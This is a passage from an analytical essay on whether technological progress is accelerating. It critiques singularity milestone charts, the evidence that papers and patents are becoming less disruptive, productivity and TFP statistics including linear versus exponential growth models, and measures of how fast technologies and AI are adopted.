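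accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variation over ten billion years. The formula gives about one milestone per thousand years around the year 29 and about one per century around 1829. Kurzweil had called the pattern exponential, but it is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2029.

Korotayev then repeated the analysis with a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who had used entirely different sources. The constant was 1.886 instead of 2.054, and the date of the singularity was 2027. Korotayev had distrusted such lists until he saw this agreement, which he takes as evidence of a real law of evolution on Earth.

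### A straight line by construction

A simpler explanation is the way the events are chosen. Suppose important events have happened at a constant rate of one every ten years for the past million years. A historian covering the whole period on one page cannot list all 100,000 events, and so chooses six: one from 1,000,000 years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, and so on down to 10 years ago.

| Years before the list was made | Years until the next event on the list | Listed events per 1,000 years |
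|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 0.0011 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 90 | 11 |
| 10 | – | – |

The gap between each event and the next is nine-tenths of the first event's age, so the dots form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. The number of listed events per year is 1.11 divided by the number of years before the list was made. This is Korotayev's formula with a different constant, and it reaches infinity on the day the historian finishes the list. Historians who followed the same rule in the year 1000 or in 1900 would therefore have found a singularity in their own year. The one in 1900 would have chosen events from 1800 and 1890.

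The constant depends only on how closely the historian spaces the events. If each event is twice as old as the next, counting back from the singular date, the constant is exactly 2. Korotayev's two constants correspond to ratios of 1.95 and 2.13. His formula may therefore describe how people make lists. The dates of 2027 and 2029 fall a few decades after the lists were finished because neither compiler filled the most recent years with events. Panov's last gap runs from 1950, the start of the information age, to 1991, the collapse of the Soviet bloc. Multiplying those 41 years by 1.886 gives 77, and 77 years after 1950 is 2027. The date given by a law supposed to cover four billion years thus seems to come from this one gap. Panov's own method gave 2004 for the same list.

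Korotayev stresses that the two lists barely correspond for much of the history of life. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov lists seven, and they are mostly different events. If different events produce the same spacing, the spacing could come from how both men chose their milestones. But two people sampling a hyperbolic history would also find the same spacing, so the agreement doesn't show which explanation is right.

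People have good reasons to favor recent events. They remember them better, fewer records survive from earlier times, and a timeline that stopped in 1600 would seem unfinished. A timeline's format also affects which events are chosen. Sagan compressed the history of the universe into one calendar year, in which a second stands for about 475 years. His list has an event every 400 or 500 years over the past 4,800 years, with no acceleration. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, suspected that Sagan had been filling in one event per second.

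Yet Modis's own method has a similar problem. He pooled 302 dates and sorted them into time bins that widen geometrically towards the past, choosing the widths so that each bin held one cluster of events, which became a milestone. Bins like these would produce geometrically spaced milestones even if the events were spread evenly through time. Modis says he fitted the bins to clusters he had already seen in the data, but a reader cannot easily tell whether the clusters depend on the choice of bins.

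The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000) whether people who saw such trends were playing connect-the-dots with an arbitrary selection of milestones. Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) added that Kurzweil's axes make large errors look small. On a chart that covers ten powers of ten, doubling the gap between two milestones moves the dot by only 3 per cent of the chart's height, so an error that would ruin most forecasts is hard to see.

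### Can anyone extend the line?

In Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum extended Kurzweil's line to the right and found that the singularity should already have happened. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued on his blog, The Technium, that the curve on any chart of this kind seems to shoot up "just about now", whenever someone draws it.

In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil said that nobody can validly extend a line on a chart with two logarithmic axes. He said that the time axis must be linear, as it is in the charts of computer price and performance on which he based his forecasts. In a 2012 reply to Modis, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he again limited his claim to information technologies, saying that his law of accelerating returns concerns their capacity and price-performance and that counterexamples from other fields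 do not refute it.

This is a reasonable defence of his forecasts, but it leaves little use for the milestone charts. If nobody may extend them, they can't be used to predict the future, and if the selection objection is right, they are also weak evidence about the past. Technological change is certainly faster than biological evolution, and faster now than in the Stone Age, but this was known without the charts. To add anything, they would have to show how the rate has risen, and the choice of events matters most for that.

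### Modis's rival forecast

Modis drew the opposite conclusion from much the same milestones. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If the milestones on a short list of great ones are about equally important, the complexity each adds is proportional to 1 divided by the gap that follows. Halving the gap from 50 years to 25 therefore doubles the added complexity, from 0.02 to 0.04 in relative terms.

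In 2002 Modis fitted two curves to these numbers, using each milestone's position on the list in place of its date. In the exponential version, each gap is 47 per cent as long as the one before, so the next gaps would last 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years. All the remaining gaps add up to about 25 years, so growth that is exponential in the number of milestones becomes infinite at a finite date. In the logistic version, complexity grows fastest around 1990 and then more slowly. Modis expected the next three milestones after 38, 45 and 69 years.

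The logistic curve fitted better than the exponential, but Modis put the confidence levels at 70 and 30 per cent, and neither is low enough to reject a curve. He also appealed to common sense, since the exponential implied that people alive in 2026 would have witnessed all the change that could ever take place. As a check, he fitted a logistic curve to another author's list of 13 events and found a peak around 1860, which he called "exceptionally good agreement" with 1990. The agreement is good only relative to the age of the universe. For people living in the twenty-first century, a difference of 130 years determines whether the slowdown has barely begun or is well under way.

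Two decades later, Modis compared the forecasts with events in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*. After the internet milestone in 1995, the exponential curve predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but Modis saw none. The logistic curve predicted the next one around 2033, which he suggested might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

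Modis published dates for his forecasts and later revisited them, which most forecasters don't do. But he also chose which events counted as milestones. Someone else might have picked the smartphone for 2008, or the gene-editing tool CRISPR or deep learning for the following decade. Modis recalls an acquaintance telling him that Facebook was as important as the internet. He doubted that Thomas Edison would have agreed, and nobody has a rule for deciding who is right.

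Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, dates the next milestone, the emergence of AI, to 2023, ten years before his logistic forecast and fifteen years after the first exponential one. For this study he cut the list to 14 milestones in human history, drawn from 128 events. Nobel laureates and other scientists supplied some of the events, and ChatGPT supplied 25, which he checked and edited.

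### Where the peak comes from

*The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, May 2026) applies the same rule to 14 milestones. Modis fits a bell-shaped curve to only the first 13, because the contribution of the last one, AI, depends on the time until the next milestone, which hasn't happened yet. The curve peaks near the present and puts the next milestone around 2050.

The table compares the gaps between his recent dates with the gaps that his fitted curve implies.

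| Milestone | Date | Years until the next in his list | Years until the next on his curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial revolution | 1800 | 103 | 149 |
| Modern physics | 1903 | 46 | 74 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1949 | 46 | 42 |
| Internet, genome sequencing | 1995 | 28 | 29 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2023 | unknown | 27 |
| Next milestone | 2050 | unknown | 35 |

Modis's arithmetic is right, but his data don't show the slowdown. The gaps go from 103 years to 46, then 46 again, then 28, the shortest on the list. He takes the repeated 46 as a sign that the gaps have begun to shorten more slowly, but no gap is longer than the one before it. The peak appears because he fitted a curve that must have one, and that curve misses two of the last four gaps by nearly half or more.

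The result also depends heavily on one date. Many researchers would date the AI milestone to 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The last gap would then be 17 years, and the milestones would seem to speed up sharply. Modis dates each milestone by when society began to feel its effects, which favours 2023. By that rule, though, 1995 is an odd date for sequencing the human genome, since scientists announced the first draft in 2000.

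In the preprint *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity*, Modis (2023) expected AI to add somewhat less complexity than the internet, but two years later he expected it to add slightly more. By his definition, nobody can know which estimate is right until another great milestone arrives. If that happened in 2033, AI would get a complexity of 0.1, almost three times the internet's, which would contradict his curve. His forecast is therefore testable, provided people can agree on what counts as the next milestone.

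In a 2012 book chapter, Modis considered the selection objection himself, asking whether acceleration might appear only because important events fade from memory over time. He answered that the greatest milestones are unlikely to be forgotten, and that his forecasts depend mostly on the six since the Renaissance. This is a better defence against the charge that he has forgotten great events of the Stone Age than against bias in the recent milestones, since a person choosing six events from the past 550 years can still space them more closely towards the present.

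### Counting innovations per person

A longer list depends less on one person's choices. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at an American naval research centre, used more than 7,000 events from *The History of Science and Technology*, a reference book by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans. In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), he divided the number of events in each period by the world's population. Innovations per person rose until 1873 and then fell. By 2005 there were about seven a year for every billion people, roughly the same rate as in 1600. He fitted a curve with a ceiling to the data and estimated that humanity had already made 85 per cent of the technological progress that would ever be economically worthwhile.

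Although the rate of innovation per person had returned to its 1600 level by 2005, the total number of innovations a year was roughly twelve times higher. At seven innovations per billion people a year, the world's population of about 550 million in 1600 produced about four a year, and its population of 6.5 billion in 2005 produced about 45. A person in 2005 would therefore have seen far more new technology each year, even if the average person contributed no more of it.

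Huebner instead measured how much invention the world gets from each person. This matters for the population models, since Kremer assumed that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something. A lower rate per person would weaken the link between population and technology. But much of the population growth after 1873 took place in countries where few people had the schooling or equipment to do research, and where Western historians were less likely to notice inventions. The average could therefore fall even if engineers everywhere were as inventive as before.

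The choice of source matters here too, but it may bias the count against recent inventions, the opposite of the bias in Kurzweil's lists. Historians need time to recognise an important invention, so a book from 2004 probably undercounts the 1990s. An editor with a fixed number of pages also cannot give the twentieth century a hundred times as much space as the sixteenth, even if a hundred times as much happened.

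John Smart, a futurist who founded an organisation to study accelerating change, replied in *Measuring Innovation in an Accelerating World* (2005). He argued that more and more innovation happens inside machines, where people don't see it. A historian records the first car as an event but not the thousands of improvements in a modern car's software, some of which computers helped to find. A count of the events people notice could therefore level off while technology kept accelerating.

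Smart is right that such lists miss gradual improvement, which performance records capture better. But if the missing innovations are invisible, nobody can count them, and the same argument could explain away any decline. His reply shows that Huebner's figures are compatible with acceleration but provides no evidence that it is occurring.

Huebner's second series, American patents per head, peaked in 1915, but the rate has since passed that peak. The United States granted about 43,000 patents in 1915, or 430 per million inhabitants. In 2019 it granted about 167,000 to its own residents alone, or roughly 510 per million. The increase doesn't prove that Americans had become more inventive, because Congress created a specialised appeals court in 1982 that was friendlier to patent holders, and companies began to patent software in large numbers. But since a change in the law can reverse a decline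 in patents per head, the earlier decline was not good evidence of a limit to technology.

Counts of scientific papers don't depend on patent law and have grown more steadily than patent counts. In *Growth Rates of Modern Science* (2021), Lutz Bornmann, Robin Haunschild and Rüdiger Mutz estimated average growth of about 4 per cent a year since the early days of scientific journals, a doubling every 17 years. Their best-fitting models divide this history into several periods with different growth rates. But paper counts partly measure effort. If twice as many scientists write twice as many papers, the count doubles whether or not they discover twice as much.

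### Are papers and patents becoming less disruptive?

Counting papers doesn't measure their effect, so researchers have turned to citations. In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk analysed 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million American patents from 1976 to 2010. They used an index that measures whether a paper replaced its sources in later work or added to them.

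To score a paper, they took everything published in the next five years that cites either the paper or the works in its reference list. Each later work gets:

- +1 if it cites the paper but none of the paper's references
- −1 if it cites both
- 0 if it cites only the references

The index averages the scores of later works, which are +1 for citing only the paper, −1 for citing both the paper and its references, and 0 for citing only the references. If ten works cite only the paper, four cite both and six cite only the references, the index is (10 − 4) ÷ 20, or 0.3. It ranges from −1, for work that consolidates existing knowledge, to +1, for work that makes its predecessors irrelevant. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores high because later biologists cited it without the earlier proposals it had displaced.

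The average disruptiveness score of papers fell from 0.52 in 1945 to 0.04 in 2010 in the social sciences, and from 0.36 to about zero in the physical sciences. For patents on computers and communications, it fell from 0.30 in 1980 to 0.06 in 2010. But Park and his colleagues also found that the yearly number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed about the same. In their data, the average fell mainly because the number of other papers and patents grew so much. News reports nevertheless treated the result as proof that science was slowing down.

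If the number of major advances per year were constant and each added the same amount to technology, growth would be linear rather than accelerating. A constant number would also mean that each advance took more research effort than before.

### The missing references

In a 2024 paper, *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Vincent Holst and colleagues challenged the result. They noticed that when a database has no references for a paper, every later work that cites the paper counts as +1, because none can be recorded as also citing its references. The paper's index is then exactly 1, the maximum, however ordinary the paper is.

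Papers with no recorded references, which score 1 on the disruption index, are more common among older papers because databases captured their reference lists less completely. Suppose they make up 30 per cent of papers in an early year and 2 per cent in a late one, while all other papers average 0.03 in both years. The overall average falls from 0.32 to 0.05, a drop of about 85 per cent that comes entirely from better records and not from papers becoming less disruptive.

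Holst and colleagues found that the plotting software had left these extreme values out of the original charts, which helps explain why reviewers missed them. When they removed the entries from the calculation, most of the decline disappeared. When they instead kept the zero-reference entries and shuffled the citations at random, the decline still appeared. Finally, they looked up the original documents and found that most did contain references, so most of the zeros were gaps in the database.

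Park, Leahey, Funk and colleagues replied in 2025, in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, that their critics had used a different database with nearly three times as many zero-reference papers, including types of document that specialists normally exclude. They also reran the analysis without the disputed entries and still found a statistically significant decline in the disruptiveness of both papers and patents. According to the reply, the critics' own regression also showed such a decline, which the critique had not reported.

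Both sides can be right, because they defend different claims. With millions of papers, even a tiny decline is statistically significant. The reply makes a fair case that some decline remains, and treats it as large enough to matter. But the headline figures of 80 to 100 per cent come from averages that include the disputed entries. A much smaller fall in the index would be weak evidence that science had changed in kind.

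Another problem is that reference lists have grown longer, as Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli pointed out in *The Disruption Index Is Biased by Citation Inflation*. Suppose each later work that cites a paper has a 2 per cent chance of also citing any given reference in that paper. If the paper has 10 references, 18 per cent of those later works will also cite at least one of them. If it has 40, 55 per cent will. Leaving aside works that cite only the references, the index falls from 0.63 to −0.11 simply because the bibliography is longer. Park and his colleagues had tried to adjust for changing citation habits, but the two groups disagree about whether the adjustments are sufficient.

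For patents, Jeffrey Macher, Christian Rutzer and Rolf Weder found a simpler cause of the apparent decline in *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?* (2024). The original data began in 1976 and ignored citations to anything older, so a patent from 1980 seemed to have few predecessors, while one from 2005 had most of its predecessors in the data. When they restored the older citations, most of the decline disappeared. This is the clearest of the tests because it uses facts about old patents that anyone can look up, and it removes much of the case for a collapse in disruptive invention.

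### Breakthrough patents come in waves

In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021), Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Matt Taddy compared the wording of about nine million American patents issued since 1840, without using citations. This let them study the nineteenth century, even though the patent office only began to print citations on patents in 1947.

One measure of a patent's importance compares its wording with that of earlier and later patents, giving extra weight to words that were rare when the inventor applied. A patent scores highly if it differs from those of the previous few years but resembles many that follow. An early telephone patent, for example, uses terms that were rare before it and common afterwards. The score is the patent's similarity to later patents divided by its similarity to earlier ones, and roughly the top tenth count as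 breakthroughs.

Breakthroughs per head rose and fell in three waves. Electricity and transport led the first, in the 1880s; chemicals and electricity led the second, in the 1920s and 1930s; and computers and communications led the third, which began in the 1980s. The third wave is hard to reconcile with Huebner's single peak in 1873, and the long dips between waves don't fit easily with a rate that climbs smoothly towards infinity.

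The waves fit Kurzweil's picture of one technology replacing another, but not his claim that replacements arrive ever faster. The first two waves are about forty-five years apart, and the second and third about fifty-five. Two intervals can't establish a trend, and the dates are approximate.

The index covers only one country's patents, so it misses inventions that firms keep secret and most advances in pure science. Identifying a breakthrough takes years of later patents, so the index cannot yet be used to assess the current wave of AI. Breakthroughs also differ in size, so the index can show that the 1990s produced more unusually influential patents per person than the 1950s did, but not whether the microprocessor changed life more than the electric motor.

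### What one innovation is

Counts are hard to interpret because there is no agreed unit. Modis treats nuclear energy, the transistor and the structure of DNA as one milestone. If he had listed them separately, with the first atomic bomb in 1945, the transistor in 1947 and DNA in 1953, the two-year gap after the bomb would give the bomb a complexity of 0.5, fourteen times his figure for the internet. This regrouping alone would put the peak of complexity in the 1940s and make the history of technology since then look like a long decline.

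Historians can also choose how finely to divide older inventions. They can count the steam engine as one invention or a dozen, from Thomas Newcomen's pump to James Watt's separate condenser and the high-pressure engines that drove locomotives. A historian who counts it once but counts every major version of the smartphone will find acceleration, while one who counts every version of the steam engine but treats all of digital computing as a single invention will find a slowdown.

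Counts are more useful when the same rule decides what is counted throughout and the question is narrow. If a patent office keeps its standards fixed for twenty years, its counts can show which fields are growing or shrinking. Text comparisons can date a wave of invention to within about a decade. Either method could reveal a sudden change, such as a tenfold rise in new drug candidates after laboratories adopted AI, as long as researchers checked that companies had not just started filing more applications.

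A pattern in a list of milestones can support a claim about the growth rate of technology as a whole only if it survives different groupings of the same events and appears in lists from different periods. If encyclopaedias from 1900 and 2000 both showed events crowding towards their own publication dates, the crowding would come from the editors' choices. If the 2000 edition still showed faster change around 1880 than around 1780, after a century in which minor events could drop out, that would be better evidence of acceleration. Even then, the result would depend on what editors thought worth recording, and an improvement that makes a machine slightly cheaper every year would hardly appear.

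## Productivity and adoption statistics

Improvements too small to appear in an encyclopaedia still affect economic statistics, for example by letting a firm spend less on machines to produce the same output. Economists therefore look for technological progress in productivity, the amount an economy produces relative to what it puts in. Adoption statistics more narrowly measure how many people and firms use a particular technology.

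### How economists calculate total factor productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour of work. It rises when technology improves, but it also rises when a firm buys more of the machines it already has. Total factor productivity (TFP) is an attempt to separate the two. The usual formula is

output = A × K^α × L^(1 − α)

where *K* is capital, *L* is hours worked, α (alpha) is capital's share of income, about 0.3, and *A* is TFP. Nobody observes *A*. Economists measure everything else and solve for it. If output grows by 3 per cent, capital by 4 and hours by 1, TFP grows by 3 − (0.3 × 4) − (0.7 × 1), or 1.1 per cent.

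Because *A*, or total factor productivity (TFP), is whatever capital and labour don't explain, it reflects much besides technology. In 1956 the economist Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance". Better schooling raises TFP unless statisticians adjust for it. Less discrimination also raises it. Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues estimated in 2019 that 20 to 40 per cent of American growth in output per person since 1960 came from women and Black men moving into work that suited their talents.

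TFP also misses some technological improvements. ITIF's *Is Technological Change Speeding Up?* questions whether anyone could quantify how much more comfortable a modern car is than a Model T. It adds that statisticians value output at market prices, so higher demand can look like higher productivity.

A low average can also hide rapid improvement in machines. In a preliminary growth-accounting study, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) attribute most past American TFP growth to better machines. They estimate that the productivity of capital grew at least 5 percentage points a year faster than all other productivity combined. The whole economy grew much more slowly than the productivity of capital because people, who improve slowly, still did many of the tasks.

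### The American record since 1890

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, gives the best-known account of American growth in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). In his figures, the annual growth rate rises and then falls.

| Period | Output per hour | TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1920–1970 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 1970–2014 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Total factor productivity growth recovered to about 1 per cent a year between 1994 and 2004, as firms put computers and the internet to use, and then fell to 0.4 per cent in the following decade.

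Gordon attributes the fast half-century to a cluster of inventions from the late nineteenth century, including electric power, the internal combustion engine and indoor plumbing. These inventions changed nearly every part of life, and many of the changes, such as replacing horses with motor vehicles, could happen only once. In his view, progress since 1970 has been fast mainly in entertainment, communication and computing, which account for a limited share of spending.

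The economic historian Alexander Field puts the peak within that half-century, arguing that the Depression years of 1929 to 1941 were more technologically progressive than any comparable period in American history. On either account, the fastest growth came decades after the inventions behind it, so productivity statistics are a poor guide to when people were inventing most.

### Did the statistics miss the digital economy?

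One reply to Gordon is that the slowdown is an illusion caused by mismeasurement. Search engines, maps and video calls do add little to measured output, because they cost users little or nothing. But mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if it has become worse, and statisticians have always missed some benefits. The price of an antibiotic in 1950, for example, was also a poor measure of its value to the patient.

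In 2017, Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, tested whether American productivity growth only appeared to slow after 2004 because official statistics missed gains from digital technology. Output was about 3 trillion dollars a year lower than it would have been if productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace, and published estimates of the uncounted value of digital services fell far short of that. Productivity growth had also slowed in dozens of other countries, and it had not slowed more in those that made or used more digital technology. David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf had found in 2016 that official figures understated improvements in computers, but that the problem was no worse after 2004 than before.

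A newer version of the argument concerns timing. Suppose a firm with 100 workers moves five of them from production to redesigning its work around new software. Measured output falls by about 5 per cent while hours stay the same, even though the redesign is valuable. When the redesign pays off years later, measured productivity rises by more than actual productivity. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

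A test on five advanced economies, published in the International Productivity Monitor (2026), suggests that standard figures may understate TFP growth by up to 1.6 percentage points a year in the United States, largely because of investment in software, and by much less in Europe and Japan. A 1.6-point correction would lift recent American growth above Gordon's 1920–1970 average. But a fair comparison would need the same kind of correction for earlier booms, since firms that installed electric motors also spent years on redesign and training that nobody counted as output.

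### Constant amounts instead of constant percentages

The New York University economist Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that normal progress adds a constant amount each year, not the constant percentage that everyone else in this dispute assumes. If American TFP in 1947 is set to 1, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. That increase was 2.45 per cent of TFP in 1947 but only about 1.2 per cent by the late 1980s, because TFP had doubled. On this account, there was no American slowdown.

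In his simplest test, two forecasters in 1983 have data going back to 1947. One uses a straight line and the other an exponential curve, and the two fit the data about equally well. TFP has risen by 0.0245 a year, from 1 to 1.88. Over the next 36 years, the exponential forecaster expects it to rise by another 88 per cent, to about 3.5, while the linear forecaster expects it to rise by another 0.88, to about 2.8. Actual TFP to 2019 followed the straight line much more closely.

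Philippon then repeated the exercise for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019, updating both the linear and exponential trends every year. The linear forecasts were more accurate in every country, and the exponential model's ten-year errors were 30 to 60 per cent larger.

Callum Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth models), López-Salido and Philippon ran a more formal test in *Is Growth Additive?* (2026). They started in 1890 with a 90 per cent weight on the exponential model and adjusted that weight according to how well each model forecast the next ten years. The American data were inconclusive until the late 1960s. By the 1980s nearly all the weight had moved to the linear model, where it stayed apart from a short dip in the 2000s. The linear model also did better in almost all the other countries. Ireland was an exception, and China's record was ambiguous.

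These results call for caution because many of these countries were catching up with the United States, and growth usually slows as a country runs out of foreign methods to copy, whatever happens at the frontier. The exponential model may also do worse for a reason unrelated to the trend. Before the Second World War, American TFP growth typically differed from its average by 4.9 percentage points a year, compared with 1.5 afterwards, while the swings measured in absolute amounts hardly changed. A model that assumes constant percentage swings does badly on such data even if its trend is right. But Jones and colleagues also compared the size of the forecasting errors, which does not depend on that assumption, and the linear model still did better.

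### Rare breaks between straight lines

A single straight line cannot describe productivity over several centuries, since it would fall below zero in the recent past. Philippon therefore uses a few lines with breaks between them. He takes Britain as the leading economy before the First World War and the United States after it, and sets each country's productivity in 1890 to 1. The British figures are rougher because he had to estimate total factor productivity from income per person.

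| Period | Amount added each year |
|---|---|
| Britain, 1650–1830 | 0.0014 |
| Britain, 1830–1914 | 0.0058 |
| United States, 1890–1933 | 0.017 |
| United States, 1933–2019 | 0.057 |

The last figure is probably too low. American TFP rose from about 1.75 in 1933 to about 8 in 2019, an average increase of 0.073 a year, and Jones and colleagues estimate an annual increase of around 0.07 since 1950. Either way, the annual increase more than tripled in the 1930s. Philippon links the breaks to general-purpose technologies, and the 1930s break to electricity and the internal combustion engine.

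He chose the breaks after seeing the data, and a line with several breaks can follow almost any curve, so the forecasting tests are much better evidence than the close fit. In the National Bureau of Economic Research version of their paper, Jones and colleagues call American growth "conditionally additive", meaning that, given the current trend, the best forecast of the next addition does not grow with the level already reached.

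This is a problem for the continuation view. Within each era the growth rate falls, as it does in the general growth equation when the exponent *r* is 0. Living standards can still rise by a larger amount each year, because firms add machines as technology improves. But the exponential and linear models soon give different forecasts of how much they rise. Philippon calculates that over the 40 years from 2020, with population held constant, American output would double under the exponential model and rise by 59 per cent under the linear one.

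The result gives more support to the break view, but that support is still limited. The largest accelerations in this record are breaks, and AI could cause another. Philippon says exponential growth in services is almost impossible to imagine "short of a true AI revolution". But each past break led to faster linear growth, not runaway growth. He estimates the chance of a break at 0.5 to 1 per cent a year, or roughly one every century or two, and three examples are too few for a more precise estimate.

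### American productivity in 2026

The latest quarterly figures cover labour productivity, not TFP. Preliminary official data show that output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, or about 0.9 per cent in three months (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). It rose by 2.1 per cent over the year. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by an average of 2.2 per cent a year, compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019.

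Productivity figures can change considerably after publication. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its figures for hours worked in 2024 and 2025 downwards and left its output figures unchanged. This revision and the increase in the fourth quarter of 2025 raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent a year.

Output per hour has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since 2019, which may not be a lasting break from the earlier trend. Philippon finds that TFP in the American business sector rises by a constant 0.0276 a year, on a scale where its 1947 level is 1. If capital keeps pace, output per hour grows about 1.4 times as fast as TFP. By a rough calculation, this linear trend predicts growth in output per hour of 1.4 per cent a year for 2007 to 2019, close to the actual 1.5. For the years since 2019 it predicts about 1.3 per cent, almost a full point below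 actual growth. Productivity also grew faster than the trend between 1995 and 2004, by about 3 per cent a year against a predicted 1.6, but that boom faded after almost a decade.

Economists attribute some of the recent growth to AI, mostly to spending on it. When productivity growth reached 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the business magazine ColoradoBiz reported that economists thought AI investment was boosting output while hiring slowed. Building a data centre adds to output even if the software it runs never makes anyone more productive. In November 2026 the Arabic-language newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported that economists and policymakers were still hoping for large productivity gains from AI spending.

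Timing also counts against AI as the main cause. The period of faster average productivity growth starts in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released, and growth in the most recent year was no higher than that average. The pandemic closed many firms and moved many workers to new jobs, which could have raised productivity without any new technology.

Surveys offer a more direct estimate of generative AI's effect on productivity. In early 2025 the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming reported that American workers who used generative AI said it saved them 5.4 per cent of their working hours. Averaged over all workers, including those who didn't use it, the saving was 1.4 per cent of hours, which they converted into a productivity gain of about 1.1 per cent. That would be the total gain over about two years, not an annual rate, and the estimate depends on workers judging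 correctly how long their tasks would have taken without AI.

### How long technologies take to reach a country

The most thorough measurements of adoption come from the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) covers 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. Most countries have no record of when a technology was first used, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the shape of the usage curve. In their model, use rises steeply just after a technology arrives and more slowly later, so a country where use is still rising steeply must have adopted the technology recently.

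Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, with large differences between countries and between technologies. The delay shrank throughout the two centuries they studied, starting long before digital technology. For each decade later that a technology was invented, the delay was about four years shorter.

Shorter adoption delays can make change feel faster even if invention is steady. If two technologies are invented ten years apart and the second takes four years less to reach the average country, they arrive there six years apart. New technologies would then arrive about 1.7 times as often as people invent them. But a delay cannot fall below zero, so this kind of acceleration has to end.

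A technology's arrival in a country also differs from its widespread use. One telephone in the capital counts as arrival but does little for the rest of the country. In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that adoption delays in poor and rich countries had converged, while the gap in how intensively they used each technology had widened.

### Why "years to 50 million users" misleads

Popular charts present a much more dramatic acceleration, typically listing 75 years for the telephone to reach 50 million users, 38 for radio, 13 for television and 4 for the internet. They usually end with ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its release in November 2022, according to analysts at the bank UBS.

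Fifty million users represent different shares of the population at different dates. In 1900, they would have been about two-thirds of the 76 million people in the United States. Today, they are about one in 160 people worldwide.

The charts also use inconsistent starting dates. In 1969, engineers made the first connections of the network that became the internet, but the charts count from the 1990s, when the public began using it. They do not count radio from the start of public use. Regular broadcasting in the United States began in 1920, and by 1930 about 12 million American families, or roughly 50 million people, had a set. Radio therefore reached 50 million people in about ten years, not the 38 shown in the charts. Gisle Hannemyr, a Norwegian computer scientist, traced several of these figures in 2003 and found that radio, television and the internet had spread through American homes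 at very similar rates.

Adopting the telephone also took more effort than adopting ChatGPT. A telephone company had to run a wire to each house, and the household had to pay for it. ChatGPT reached people who already owned a phone or computer and had an internet connection, and anyone could try it free. Its rapid spread was therefore due in large part to decades of slower investment in networks and devices.

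A fairer comparison uses the same population and similar starting points. Bick, Blandin and Deming found that about 40 per cent of working-age Americans had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. The internet had reached about 20 per cent two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and the personal computer had reached about the same share three years after the first IBM model. By this measure, generative AI spread about twice as fast.

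### Factories and the electric motor

Electrification shows how long a technology can take to raise productivity after people start using it. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David reported that electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900. Their share reached about half only around 1920.

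A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Factories had several floors so that every machine could be close to the shaft, and when one belt broke, a whole section might stop. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else.

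The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them all on one floor, and switch off those they weren't using. But this layout often required a new building, along with engineers and architects who knew how to design it. Owners with a sound steam-powered factory had good reason to wait until it wore out.

TFP growth in American manufacturing was about 5 percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the decade before, and David found that the growth of electric motor capacity could statistically account for about half of that acceleration. He was responding to the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Computer-related growth picked up in the mid-1990s but faded after about a decade, so the parallel with electricity was only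 partly right.

### How many people and firms use AI

OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, an eightfold increase in less than two years. In a count of weekly users, someone who asks for one recipe counts the same as a programmer who uses it all day.

Figures for firms are much lower. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses about AI. It originally asked whether a business had used AI in producing goods or services during the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to a little under 10 per cent two years later. In late 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to cover any business function, such as marketing or accounting, and about 18 per cent said yes. If the two series are joined, adoption appears to nearly double within weeks, but only because the wording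 changed.

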